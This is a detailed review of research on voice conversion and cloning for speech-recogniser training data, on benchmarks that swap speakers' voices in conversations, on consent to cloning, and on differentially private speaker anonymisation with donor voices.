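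vec2wav 2.0 reduces the source speech to discrete tokens, using a model called vq-wav2vec that removes much of the timbre but keeps most of the pronunciation and prosody. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *vec2wav 2.0*, take the timbre from WavLM features of the reference recording. The network that combines the two ignores the order of the reference features, so it can learn how the person sounds without copying what they said or its rhythm. The average of the reference features, *s*, then adjusts a function applied repeatedly inside the vocoder:

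*f*(*x*, *s*) = *x* + sin²((*α* + *T*(*s*)) *x*) / (*β* + ½*T*(*s*))

The sine term helps the vocoder produce the repeating patterns found throughout voiced speech. The values *α* and *β* are fixed after training, while *T*(*s*) changes the frequency and size of the ripple to suit the reference speaker. The system learned from about 360 hours of English without transcripts. In tests with three-second English references, listeners rated the converted speech 4.46 out of 5 for similarity to the reference speaker. The score was 4.33 with reference speakers of five other languages, although the source speech was always English. For the bank calls, the system had to convert Turkish source speech using English references.

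### Why rougher speech may train a better recogniser

Ozkose and Haznedaroglu scored the audio with NISQA, a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality from 1 to 5. Scores for the real calls varied widely, as one would expect from telephone audio with varying noise, while scores for the Azure speech clustered tightly near 5. The converted speech had a wider spread of scores than the Azure speech, closer to that of the real calls, which the researchers suggest is why it trained the recogniser better.

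The idea is plausible because a recogniser trained on only two flawless voices can rely on details of those voices that no real caller shares. If the same vowel appears in many voices, with slightly different flaws, the recogniser has to rely on what the versions have in common. But the conversions changed both the voice and the sound quality, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Adding telephone noise to the Azure speech without changing the voices would have been an easy comparison.

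High quality scores do not guarantee good training data. *On the Problem of Text-To-Speech Model Selection for Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) compared several TTS systems and found no direct relation between their NISQA quality scores and the accuracy of recognisers trained on their speech. Speech from one system, Grad-TTS, scored lower than speech from two others and was harder for a recogniser to transcribe, but it trained a better recogniser.

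### When the data already has 2,457 speakers

Ogun, Colotte and Vincent (2025), in *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR*, found voice conversion an ineffective way to add speakers. They started with 50 hours of English, already covering 2,457 speakers, from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. Their converter used a flow much like OpenVoice's.

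A recogniser trained only on the real recordings had a WER of 46.30% on other Common Voice recordings. Adding 100 hours of converted copies lowered WER to 46.04% when the copies used the voices of 2,457 new speakers, and to 46.09% when they used eight times as many. On the clean recordings in LibriSpeech, the converted copies raised WER from 21.18% to about 23%.

Ogun and colleagues suggest that conversion did less well than TTS because it adds no new sentences. This can only be part of the explanation, because TTS also did better in their test where it added no new sentences. When they used TTS to regenerate the 50 hours of text in the original speakers' voices, WER fell to 43.44%, compared with 46.97% for 50 hours of converted copies. TTS also gave each sentence a new delivery, which may help a recogniser more than a new timbre does.

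Adding background noise to half of the converted clips lowered WER from 46.97% to 43.63%, a larger improvement than any number of new voices gave. The researchers did not try adding noise to the unconverted recordings, which might have worked just as well.

### Whether starting variety explains the disagreement

The obvious explanation for the two studies' different results is that new voices help a recogniser trained on two speakers but not one trained on 2,457. Several experiments have varied the number of voices directly, though they used text-to-speech voice cloning instead of conversion.

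Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Synthetic Speech Data for ASR Fine-tuning*, generated sets of synthetic Hindi speech, each about 43 hours long, using between 1 and 10,000 cloned voices. They fine-tuned Whisper, a recogniser already trained on many languages, on each set. Averaged over eight test sets, WER fell from 61.3% with one voice to 54.6% with ten, then rose to 66.7% with 100 and was 65.9% with 10,000. The researchers attributed the lack of further gains to Whisper's earlier exposure to many speakers. That would explain a plateau, but not results worse than with one voice. Some of the reference clips, which came from recordings of spontaneous speech, may have produced poor clones.

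In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) kept the number of synthetic clips at 16,000 and varied the number of cloned children from 5 to 80. On real speech from the collection that supplied the voices and text, word error rate (WER) stayed between 17.0% and 17.9%. On a different collection, WER fell from 22.6% with 5 voices to 20.8% with 40 and did not improve with 80. The text mattered more than the voices. On the first collection, WER was 17.7% when the clips used its own text in unrelated children's voices, and 24.5% when they used its own children's voices with unrelated text.

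Gains can continue for longer. *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025) describes a test on Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, with 100 hours of synthetic speech and the same text throughout. Recognition generally improved as the number of voices rose from 40 to 100, though the improvement may have been levelling off.

These results fit the explanation fairly well. A recogniser that starts with two voices can benefit from more, while one that starts with 2,457 already has far more than the number at which most of the gains seem to end. The results also suggest that most of the 1,281 LibriSpeech readers were unnecessary.

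But the two studies differ in other ways too. In the call-centre study, conversion helped a lot when the recogniser was trained on synthetic speech alone, whereas Ogun and colleagues always included real recordings. At 50 hours of real speech, both studies found almost no benefit from conversion, so their results are closer than their conclusions imply. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would use the same converter and the same amount of speech and vary only the number of speakers at the start.

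### Air traffic control

Conversion may fail to help even when real speech is very scarce, as a study of radio conversations between pilots and controllers shows. In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had only 1 hour and 12 minutes of real recordings for fine-tuning Whisper in each run. The recordings came from seven airports and were full of radio noise and non-native accents.

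The researchers separated the speech from the noise and used kNN-VC to convert it into the voices of 24 non-native speakers of English. They then narrowed the frequency range to that of a radio channel and put the original background noise back. For comparison, they used a TTS system to read the same transcripts in cloned voices, with and without the radio effects.

| Speech used for fine-tuning | WER when used alone | WER when added to real recordings |
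|---|---|---|
| None | 63.32% | – |
| Real recordings | 22.69% | – |
| TTS | 53.88% | 22.90% |
| TTS with radio effects | 33.77% | 21.69% |
| Converted recordings | 26.46% | 22.45% |
| Converted recordings with radio effects | 24.18% | 22.54% |

Training on the converted recordings alone worked nearly as well as training on the real ones. This is a modest achievement, because the conversion changed the timbre of real recordings but kept the pilots' and controllers' hurried delivery. Adding the converted recordings to the originals brought no significant improvement. The best result with real recordings, 21.64%, came from a method that gave native-sounding synthetic speech a foreign accent. Bagat and colleagues conclude that variety of accent matters more than variety of speakers in this setting.

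The radio effects alone removed 37% of the errors from the recogniser trained on TTS. This suggests that the 97.10% error rate in the call-centre study was partly due to clean training audio, and that simulated telephone noise might have achieved much of what conversion did. The advantage of converted recordings over TTS also suggests a limit on what conversion could do for the bank calls. The converted speech took on each reader's timbre but kept the delivery of Azure's two stock voices, whereas real callers hesitate and mumble.

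### Voices that go in but never come out

A recogniser produces text, so one trained on a LibriSpeech reader's converted voice cannot speak in that voice. A system that produces speech can also be trained on converted voices without being able to speak in them. SynthVC (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is a small converter for live use in Mandarin. Its developers started with about 88,000 recordings of 218 speakers from the Aishell3 collection. For each training recording, they drew six clips at random from a pool of 400,000 in Emilia, a large speech collection, and used Seed-VC to convert the recording into those six voices.

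SynthVC then learned to undo the conversion. Its input was a converted clip and a number identifying the speaker, and its target was the original Aishell3 recording. The Emilia voices trained it to handle varied source speakers, but it has no numbers for the people in Emilia and takes no reference recording, so a user can only choose one of the Aishell3 speakers. SynthVC's standard version scored 0.626 on an automatic measure of similarity to its target speakers, against 0.611 for Seed-VC, although listeners preferred Seed-VC (4.34 against 3.77 out of 5). SynthVC's total delay was 77 milliseconds.

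This design protects people only from the finished model. Making the training data required generating more than 500,000 clips in which Emilia speakers appear to say sentences from Aishell3. Anyone who obtained those clips, or the converted bank calls, would have recordings of real people's voices saying things they never said.

It is doubtful that training data of this kind needs recognisable voices at all. Bian, Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, blended the timbre vectors of two people before conversion:

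*t*(mixed) = *λ* *t*(first speaker) + (1 − *λ*) *t*(second speaker)

They fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on 8 hours of Wolof, a West African language, together with two altered copies of every recording. Without the copies, the word error rate was 28.3%. Copies in other speakers' voices lowered it to 21.5%, and copies in blended voices to 20.2%, even though the blended speech had a lower predicted quality score (2.24 against 2.71 out of 5).

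Blending may not be better than ordinary conversion. Without a final noise-removal step, the blended voices gave 21.4%, about the same as ordinary conversion, and Bian and colleagues do not say whether the ordinary conversions went through that step. They also drew *λ* from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so about 41% of the blends took at least nine-tenths of their timbre vector from one person. Nobody measured whether those people were still recognisable from the blends.

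In the same experiment, changing the pitch, speed and loudness of the original recordings, with no reference speaker, gave a WER of 21.7%. Voice conversion using other people's voices gave a WER only 0.2 percentage points lower. Developers who want more distinct voices could also use artificial reference voices, as some anonymisation systems do.

Most of these papers do not discuss whether the reference speakers agreed to have their voices used this way. Ozkose and Haznedaroglu do not mention the consent of the LibriSpeech readers, who recorded English books and whose voices are now used for Turkish banking conversations. The SynthVC paper does not mention consent from the people in Emilia either, which Liu describes as compiled from publicly available sources on the internet. Goodarzi and colleagues mention privacy rules as a reason why recordings of children are scarce, but not whether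 the children or their parents had agreed to voice cloning. Ogun and colleagues do state that Common Voice consists of recordings by volunteers, released under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. That licence covers the recordings, but volunteers who accepted it may not have expected a converter to put their voices on someone else's words.

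## Swapping speakers in recorded conversations: the HEAR project and consent

A speech recogniser only has to get the words right, but some software also has to identify the speaker. Software that writes meeting minutes must attribute each remark to the right person, and a household voice assistant should open the calendar of whoever is speaking. Researchers can test this ability by putting one person's words into another person's voice. The test works only if the new voice is recognisable, so the purpose of the conversion here is to transfer identity.

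Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used this method in *HEAR Who Said What* to build a test, called HEAR, and a training set. HEAR, which appeared in August 2026, has 2,395 multiple-choice questions about 887 clips, which average 93 seconds and four speakers. The clips come from AMI and ICSI, two collections of recorded meetings, and VoxMM, a collection of YouTube videos that includes interviews, news and politics.

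### One sentence in another participant's voice

Nearly half of the questions come in pairs. In an invented example, Anna says, "I'm driving to Leeds on Friday." Ben says, "I haven't booked a hotel yet," and Anna adds, "There's room in my car." The question is what else the person driving to Leeds said, and the answer is "There's room in my car." In the second version of the clip, the sentence about driving to Leeds is in Ben's voice. The transcript is the same, but the right answer is now "I haven't booked a hotel yet."

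A model that relies only on the words will choose the sentence about the car for both versions, because drivers have cars. Models get a point only if they answer both versions correctly, so this approach can never score. Random guessing among the five options would succeed on 4% of pairs.

To make a swap, Lee and colleagues took a 3-to-10-second sample of the new speaker from elsewhere in the same recording. They then used a system called IndexTTS 2 to generate the chosen sentence in that voice. They replaced the original sentence with the result and left the rest of the clip unchanged.

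IndexTTS 2 and VoxCPM2 generated the swapped sentences in the training set from text in a cloned voice, although the paper describes them as voice-converted. Neither model uses Anna's recording of the sentence, so there can be no source leakage from her. Such leakage would be a serious flaw when the right answer depends on whose voice it is. However, the new sentence can differ from the original in rhythm and emphasis as well as timbre.

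Each swap in the test had to pass several checks. The similarity between the new sentence and the reference clip, measured with the ECAPA-TDNN encoder, had to exceed 0.7. Whisper had to transcribe the sentence with no word errors. Eight of the paper's authors then listened to confirm that the voice sounded like the intended person, with no mispronunciations or audible joins. They also checked that each question had exactly one right answer. About a third of the candidate questions passed every check.

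The training set, CASH (Counterfactual Audio with Speaker-level Hard negatives), has 19,422 clips and 59,762 questions. The researchers took 5,242 clips from VoxMM's training portion and added 14,180 versions of them with a swapped sentence. The similarity rule was the same as for the test, but the WER only had to be below 0.1, which allows one mistake in a sentence of 11 words or more. The researchers describe no listening check for these clips. They used a different synthesiser from the one in the test so that a model could not score well just by learning how one system sounds.

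### Models that answer from the words

Lee and colleagues tested 20 existing models and one of their own, called A2R. The table shows some of the results for questions like the one about Anna and Ben.

| Model | Right on the original clip | Right on both clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o audio | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B Instruct | 59.5% | 8.6% |
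| A2R | 91.6% | 70.8% |
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 4.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect on the original clips but right only about half the time on the swapped ones. A test without swaps would have greatly overstated its ability to tell who was speaking. The model can distinguish voices, since it matched a written sentence to the correct one of five voice samples 94.1% of the time, but it seems to rely on the words when they suggest a plausible answer.

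A2R is a version of Qwen3-Omni-30B Instruct trained on CASH. Before answering a question, it writes a transcript that labels each speaker. The training reward gave a weight of 1 to the right answer, 0.2 to the required format, and 0.5 each to attributing the words correctly, finding the right number of speakers and getting the order of turns right. A2R overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro on the paired identity questions, but on the whole benchmark Gemini scored 75.8% and A2R 60.5%.

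The swapped clips seem to explain part of A2R's improvement. A model trained on CASH without them got 43% of all the paired questions right, compared with 60% for the full version. Unless the researchers added other clips to compensate, leaving out the swapped ones also removed nearly three quarters of the training audio, so some of the difference may come from having less data.

The improvement carried over to other tests. In one, two people state their preferences, and then a clone of one of their voices asks a question such as "What is my favorite city?" Qwen3-Omni was right 61.3% of the time and A2R 97.7%, where guessing would get 50%. Five people also re-recorded 100 conversations from this test and two others. A2R answered 88 questions correctly with the human voices and 89 with the synthetic ones, while the original Qwen3-Omni answered 52 and 58, so A2R's advantage does not depend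 on synthetic speech.

### Changing the timbre alone

*SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at the same university, used voice conversion to test whether models detect when a speaker's voice changes partway through a dialogue. Developers of synthetic dialogue would like to catch this mistake automatically.

The HEAR researchers took 606 dialogues from television and film, business meetings, everyday conversations and synthetic speech. In the main test, a model receives five turns by one speaker and a separate sample of the same person. Each dialogue has three versions: one unaltered, one in which the FreeVC converter gave one of the five turns a voice of the opposite gender, and one in which it gave that turn the most similar voice available. The researchers also built an extended set with CosyVoice 3, OpenVoice and YourTTS to check that the results did not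 depend on a single converter.

Voice conversion changes mainly the timbre of the altered turn, so it isolates the voice better than HEAR's regenerated sentences do. But only the altered dialogues contain converted audio, so a model could in principle detect them from conversion flaws without comparing voices.

Even with that possible shortcut, the 12 models did poorly. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly accepted 73.9% of the unaltered dialogues. It detected 71.6% of the changes to a voice of the opposite gender but only 39.3% of the changes to a similar voice. It did better when it could compare voices directly, choosing the best match for a missing turn from three candidates 81.5% of the time.

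Most models became worse at detecting changes when they also received the other speakers' lines as text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, caught 45.5% of the gender changes from audio alone and 16.7% with the text. It accepted more than 90% of the unaltered dialogues in both cases, so the drop was not simply a change in strictness. The text was coherent in every dialogue and contained no clue about whether the voice had changed. As in HEAR, the models seem to have relied more on the plausible words than on the sound of the voice.

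### A licence is not consent to cloning

Both projects produced audio in which real people appear to say things they never said. Lee, Pyo and colleagues took some of their material from television series such as *Friends*, whose actors have widely recognised voices.

The three source collections used in the HEAR paper all have a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt the recordings, even commercially, if they give credit. But Lee, Park and colleagues state that such a licence is not consent to voice cloning, and that they did not obtain that consent from the speakers.

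Whoever holds the rights to a recording can license it. For an online video, that may be the uploader rather than everyone who speaks in it. Speakers who consent to being recorded agree only to the purposes they know about. Consent to cloning is permission to make a person's voice say something new. The people in AMI and ICSI took part in meetings recorded in the early 2000s, long before software could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, so they can hardly have agreed to cloning. The LibriSpeech readers whose voices ended up in Turkish bank calls are in a similar position. The voice actors' case against the company Lovo concerns how far the law recognises these distinctions.

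Lee, Park and colleagues restricted access to the synthetic audio because they lacked consent. The code and any annotations that don't identify anyone can be public, but people who want the audio must give their name, institution and intended use, and sign an agreement. The agreement allows only non-commercial research and forbids redistribution, impersonation and attempts to identify the speakers. The researchers can revoke access if someone breaks it. They also remove names and the records linking voices to their sources, and anyone whose voice appears in the audio can ask them to remove it.

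### Whether restricted access is enough

The checks select the most convincing fakes, so there is a real risk that someone will misuse the clips, which the restrictions reduce. In SpeakerSleuth, a detector based on ECAPA-TDNN wrongly flagged 64% of the unaltered dialogues because at least one genuine turn in each had an average similarity below 0.4 to the same speaker's other turns. HEAR's cloned sentences had to score above 0.7 on the same type of encoder. The scores are only roughly comparable because clip length and recording quality differ, but the threshold is clearly demanding.

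Each cloned sentence also appears alongside other people's voices in a real conversation. A clip of a political discussion in which two participants seem to have swapped positions could mislead people more easily than a cloned sentence on its own.

The agreement restricting access keeps the finished fakes out of circulation but does less to prevent new cloning. The original recordings are available under an open licence, so anyone can download them and run a voice-cloning system on them.

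Restricting access also cannot address the objection that nobody asked the speakers. The researchers had already made more than 14,000 clips containing cloned speech by the time anyone applied for access. Limiting who hears the clips does not resolve the objection if cloning someone without permission is wrong in itself.

The right to removal only partly helps. A speaker has to know about a clip to object to it, and the researchers did not seek the speakers' consent. They also removed the names and restricted access to the audio, which protects privacy but makes it unlikely that a speaker will ever find out. Removal applies to later releases of the dataset, and A2R has already learned from the clips. At least A2R's task is to answer questions about recordings, not to speak in the voices it was trained on.

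There is a case for going ahead without the speakers' consent. Somebody in the same conversation really said each sentence, most of the sentences are probably mundane, and the documentation labels them as artificial. The test alone includes 245 speakers from YouTube videos, and finding them all would have been difficult. Someone could reasonably decide the research is worth a small wrong to each of them. Restricted access strengthens this case only by limiting the possible harm, not by providing consent.

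The project may not have needed the participants' own voices. HEAR tests whether a model can tell that two sentences in a clip have the same voice, and the speaker's identity outside the clip does not matter. The researchers could have given each participant the voice of someone who had agreed to cloning, then swapped sentences between those voices. This would have been more work, and converting overlapping speech would probably have made the recordings less natural, but no participant would have appeared to say anything they had not said.

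### A promise not to clone

Another 2026 study, *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues), did replace a speaker's voice before generating new speech, because its contributors had been promised there would be no cloning. It examined how full-duplex voice agents, which can listen while they speak, respond when someone interjects, for example to supply a name the agent is searching for.

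The researchers had 20 hours of unscripted conversation between pairs of people. They played a conversation to an agent, PersonaPlex, and had it take over one person's side just before the other person interjected. PersonaPlex treats the earlier speech on that side as its own, so with the original recording it would probably have continued in the voice of the person it replaced. To avoid this, the researchers first converted that person's whole track to George, a stock voice from ElevenLabs. They left the other person's voice unchanged because PersonaPlex only had to listen to it.

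Keeping the promise made the results harder to interpret. When the interjection was meant to help, people responded to it without giving up their turn in 68.2% of cases, compared with 34.8% for PersonaPlex. But PersonaPlex continued from converted speech, and conversion can change the timing and prosody of words. Lu and colleagues suggest further experiments to measure how much the conversion affected PersonaPlex's responses.

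The researchers acknowledge that the conversion did not make the contributors anonymous either. What people say can identify them, and ElevenLabs had to receive the original recordings to convert them. An audit confirmed that all 39 contributors had accepted the research terms before recording, but no ethics board formally reviewed the study.

### Asking some speakers but not others

Du, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionTraceBench*, also distinguish between consent to recording and consent to cloning. The benchmark tests whether software can track how a financial decision develops in a Chinese conversation, including who was responsible for each change. Part of it uses scripted dialogues performed by 22 volunteers, who consented to recording, research use and public release. The volunteers knew that their voices might remain identifiable, but Du and colleagues did not treat their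 consent as permission to clone their voices.

The benchmark also contains 100 hours of cloned speech, made with CosyVoice 2 from 193 speaker entries in AISHELL-1 and AISHELL-3, two public collections of Mandarin recordings. For these speakers, the researchers rely on the collections' licences, so the distinction that protected the project's own volunteers did not protect them. Contributors to AISHELL-3, a text-to-speech collection, may have expected someone to synthesise their voices. Contributors to AISHELL-1 had less reason to expect this, because that collection is for speech recognition.

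Even the volunteers' protection may not last. Recordings cleared for public release carry a licence that allows non-commercial adaptation, and another research group could treat that licence as permission to clone the volunteers' voices. Volunteers can withdraw from future versions, but Du and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee recalling copies that other people already have.

Getting permission is much easier when a project needs only one voice. Paul and Fuji (2026), in *Building and Evaluating a Synthetic Bengali Speech Resource for Telecom Customer Care*, cloned a woman's voice with her permission to produce 10,000 customer-service sentences, almost 27 hours of speech. They released all of it under the CC BY 4.0 licence, with a warning against impersonation and fraud. Unlike HEAR, this dataset was made with consent and has hardly any restrictions on its use. Anyone can download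 the cloned speech and use it to train a system that speaks in her voice. Paul and Fuji do not say whether her permission covered this.

The drawback of this approach is that every clip has the same voice. Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026), the group behind SpeakerSleuth, needed many voices for *SpokenUS* because they were building simulated customers to test voice agents. They selected 542 people from the Speech Accent Archive, which has recordings of English in many accents, and cloned their voices with Qwen3-TTS. The resulting dataset has 1,034 hours of speech, including some human recordings. The simulated customers hesitate, interrupt and show emotions, including one labelled "abusive".

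The main text explains how the researchers balanced the sample by accent, age and gender, but it does not discuss whether the speakers agreed to have their voices cloned. Consent is a more pressing question here than with A2R, because the SpokenUS simulator can take a reference clip from the pool for each conversation and generate new sentences in that speaker's voice.

### When the speakers number in the thousands or more

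Getting consent from each speaker becomes impractical for the collections used to train general voice-cloning models. *EMILIA2* (2026) describes 229,000 hours of speech in 41 languages, taken from podcasts, livestreams, interviews and other internet sources. Its predecessor, Emilia, supplied reference voices for SynthVC.

The developers consider separately whether they have permission to process a recording, to train a model on it and to redistribute it. They do not treat public availability as consent. They plan to publish annotations and links to the recordings rather than the audio, and to apply removal requests to later versions. This gives speakers more control than a copied archive would. If a podcaster deletes an episode, for example, people who have not already downloaded it can no longer get it through the link.

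However, sharing links addresses redistribution but not voice cloning. The developers had already used the collection to train two models that can speak in the voice of a reference clip, and they do not report that the speakers had consented. Removing a recording from the list would keep it out of future training sets but would not remove what those two models had already learned from it.

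## Hiding one speaker behind another: anonymisation with donor voices

Speaker anonymisation replaces the voice in a recording but keeps the words, so people can share speech without revealing who spoke. The researchers who converted a contributor's track to the stock voice George anonymised one side of a conversation this way. Anonymising everyone in a large collection requires many replacement voices, which developers often take from real people, known as donor speakers.

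Developers usually test anonymisation against particular attackers, and a better attacker may succeed where those failed. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked leading systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found that all of them leaked some information about the speaker's identity. An attacker did only slightly better than random guessing against the best system, but against the worst, the right person was among the attacker's top 50 candidates 45% of the time.

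In *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a mathematical limit on what any attacker could learn from the voice. In their system, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and an encoder reduces the voice to a speaker embedding of 2,048 numbers. The system then either adds random noise to the embedding or swaps it for a donor's, and the synthesiser Qwen3-TTS reads the transcript in the resulting voice. Because this is direct cloning rather than voice conversion, the original speaker's delivery is lost.

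### What local differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a random procedure can reveal about its input. In the local version, each person's data goes through the procedure before anyone else receives it, so nobody has to trust a central organisation with the originals. A procedure *A* satisfies *ε*-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible outputs,

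Pr[*A*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*A*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

Here the inputs are two speakers' embeddings, and the output is the voice the system releases. The number *ε* is the privacy budget, and exp(*ε*) is 2.718 raised to the power *ε*. With *ε* = 1, if Anna has a 10% chance of being given a certain voice, everyone else must have at least a 3.7% chance of being given it. An attacker who starts with even odds between Anna and Ben can become at most 73% sure that the speaker was Anna. With *ε* = 4, the limit is 98%. With *ε* = 40, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the attacker could become almost certain.

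The limit applies to every attacker, and it still holds after any later processing that uses only the protected embedding. But it covers only the voice. The system releases the transcript unchanged, so a name or a favourite phrase can still identify the speaker.

### Adding noise to the embedding

An earlier system, in *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022), added noise to the speech moment by moment. Each moment used up some of the budget, so longer recordings had weaker guarantees. Tsaprazlis and colleagues add noise once, to the embedding of the whole recording. They choose a random direction in the 2,048-dimensional space and a random distance, so that the probability density of a noise vector *z* is proportional to

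exp(−*ε* |*z*| / *Δ*)

*Δ* is the greatest possible distance between two embeddings. The researchers shorten any embedding longer than 18.5 to that length, so *Δ* is 37. The average length of the noise is then 2,048 × 37 / *ε*. With *ε* = 1, it is almost 76,000, while the embedding's length is at most 18.5. The noise and the embedding have equal energy only when *ε* is about 4,700, at which the formal guarantee is meaningless in practice.

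The embeddings in the test recordings were at most 7.18 apart, so a tighter value of *Δ* could have reduced the budget about fivefold. The budget would still be far too large, and the guarantee would not hold for new speakers with more unusual embeddings. Some of the noise is also wasted on changing the embedding's length, which does not affect cosine similarity.

### Choosing a donor

The second mechanism avoids noise by releasing a donor's embedding intact. It calculates the cosine similarity *s* between the speaker and each donor in a fixed pool, then picks donor *j* with probability

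*P*(*j*) = exp(*λ* *s*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*λ* *s*(*i*)), where *λ* = *ε* / 4

The sum runs over the whole pool. A small budget makes the choice almost random, and a large one favours donors who sound like the speaker. For example, suppose the pool has only three donors:

| Donor | Similarity to the speaker | Probability at *ε* = 4 | Probability at *ε* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 46% | 98% |
| B | 0.2 | 31% | 2% |
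| C | −0.1 | 23% | 0.1% |

With *ε* = 4, *λ* is 1 and the three weights are exp(0.6) = 1.82, exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(−0.1) = 0.90. Dividing each by their total, 3.95, gives the probabilities.

The 4 in *λ* = *ε* / 4 comes from the worst case. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, so replacing one speaker with another can change a donor's similarity by at most 2 and the donor's weight by a factor of at most exp(2*λ*). The total of the weights can change by the same factor in the opposite direction, so the ratio of the donor's weight to the total can change by a factor of at most exp(4*λ*), which equals the permitted exp(*ε*).

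Real voices may stay far below this limit. Suppose a second speaker has the same three similarities in reverse order, −0.1 to donor A and 0.6 to donor C. With *ε* = 4, donor A is twice as likely to be chosen for the first speaker as for the second, while the guarantee allows a factor of 55. With *ε* = 40, donor A is about 1,100 times as likely to be chosen for the first speaker.

The system can draw a new donor for every recording or draw one per speaker and reuse it. If it draws repeatedly, each draw reveals a little more about the speaker, and the privacy budgets add up. Drawing once uses a total budget of *ε* and gives each speaker a consistent voice, but the operator needs speaker labels that do not come from the audio and must keep the speaker-donor pairings secret. A consistent voice also links all of a person's recordings, so if the words in one reveal who is speaking, the others can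 be traced to that person too.

### Why the reference audio had to go

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways to clone a voice. The model can take a speaker embedding alone, or the embedding together with a reference clip, encoded as audio tokens, and the clip's transcript. Tsaprazlis and colleagues had to remove the audio tokens because Qwen3-TTS would otherwise have largely reproduced the source speaker's voice, however the embedding was changed. The mathematical guarantee would also have failed, since it covers only speech generated with nothing from the original recording except the protected embedding and the transcript.

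An independent test in *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the tokens can matter. On clean audiobook recordings, clones made with reference audio scored 80.2 out of 100 on a combined measure of how well they matched the speaker, against 61.5 for clones made from the embedding alone. But on noisy or very short recordings, the embedding alone did slightly better.

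### Results against two kinds of attacker

Tsaprazlis and colleagues used a pool of 527 donors to anonymise the 109 speakers in VCTK, a collection of read English with about 400 recordings per person. In each trial, an attacker had one or five recordings of a suspect and had to decide whether an anonymised recording came from the same person. An "ignorant" attacker used the suspect's original recordings. A "lazy-informed" attacker knew the mechanism and budget and first anonymised the suspect's recordings in the same way, but did not know which noise or donor the system had drawn. Each attacker faced 2,000 trials per task, and in half of them the suspect was the actual speaker.

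In some trials the recordings had different texts, and in others exactly the same text. Speaker embeddings pick up traces of the words as well as the voice, so two recordings of one person look less alike when the texts differ, which makes the protection look better than it is. Same-text trials remove this effect. In the most severe cases, the suspect's recordings included the original of the anonymised one.

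With added noise, the equal error rate (EER) stayed roughly flat, although not always at 50%, until the budget exceeded about 2,600. In same-text trials at *ε* = 500, the informed attacker's EER was about 40% with one recording of the suspect and 33% with five.

Donor selection kept the EER near 50% up to a budget of about 100. At larger budgets, drawing a new donor for every recording helped the attacker, because the system kept choosing the few donors closest to the speaker. The EER fell to about 36% with different texts and 26% with the same text. With one donor per speaker, the EER stayed near 50% at every budget.

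That last result is puzzling because at very large budgets the system almost always picks the closest donor, so an informed attacker who anonymises the suspect's recordings should often get the same donor's voice. The researchers explain why extra recordings do not help when each speaker has only one donor, but not why the attacker still does no better than chance.

They also measured worst-case leakage by setting the threshold so that only 1% of wrong suspects passed, which means guessing would also pass 1% of the right ones. With noise and a budget of about 2,500, the informed attacker correctly matched 20–30% in same-text trials, so a minority of speakers remained easy to identify. With donor selection, the rate stayed at about 1% for all budgets.

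Stronger attackers might do much better. *VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) tested a different anonymiser against attackers who had 30 recordings of each suspect. Two attackers retrained their verifier on anonymised speech. The first averaged the suspect's recordings and had an EER of 36.3%, and the second used only the closest match and had an EER of 35.1%. But when at most one wrong suspect in 10,000 could be accepted, the first matched 0.18% of the right suspects and the second matched 18.8%. An attacker who used the closest match without retraining matched 0.08%. The attackers in the November study neither retrained their verifier nor used the closest match.

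An attacker could also exploit donor selection without comparing voices. Because the pool is public, the attacker could recognise the donor and calculate how likely each suspect was to receive that donor. In the three-donor example with *ε* = 40, if both speakers were equally likely at the start, hearing donor A would make the first about 1,100 times as likely as the second. How well this would work on real recordings depends on how much the suspects differ in their similarity to the donors. The study did not test such an attack, so its near-chance results at budgets of 50 or 100 are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

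### Speech quality and the value of a similar donor

Anonymisation hardly reduced speech quality. Automatically predicted naturalness was about 3.3 out of 5 for both the original recordings and the donor voices, and 3.3–3.6 for noise-protected speech. Word error rates were 2–6% with noise and 4–8% with donors. Software that identified speakers' intent lost less than 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on the anonymised speech. Noise made emotions harder to recognise and pushed the speech towards a neutral tone, while donor selection had little further effect on emotion at any budget.

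The researchers suspect that heavy noise makes the synthesiser malfunction and produce generic speech that often fails to stop. This would explain why reducing the budget below about 2,600 added little protection, but it is hard to reconcile with word error rates that never exceeded 6%.

Choosing a donor completely at random would reveal nothing about the speaker's voice. The reason to use any of the budget is to get a donor who resembles the speaker. To measure this benefit, Tsaprazlis and colleagues created a pool of 100,000 candidates by blending donor embeddings.

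| Privacy budget *ε* | Factor the guarantee allows | Average similarity of speaker and replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (random choice) | 1 | 0.004 |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 0.216 |
| 50 | About 5 × 10²¹ | 0.665 |
| 500 | About 10²¹⁷ | 0.810 |
| No limit (closest candidate) | No limit | 0.824 |

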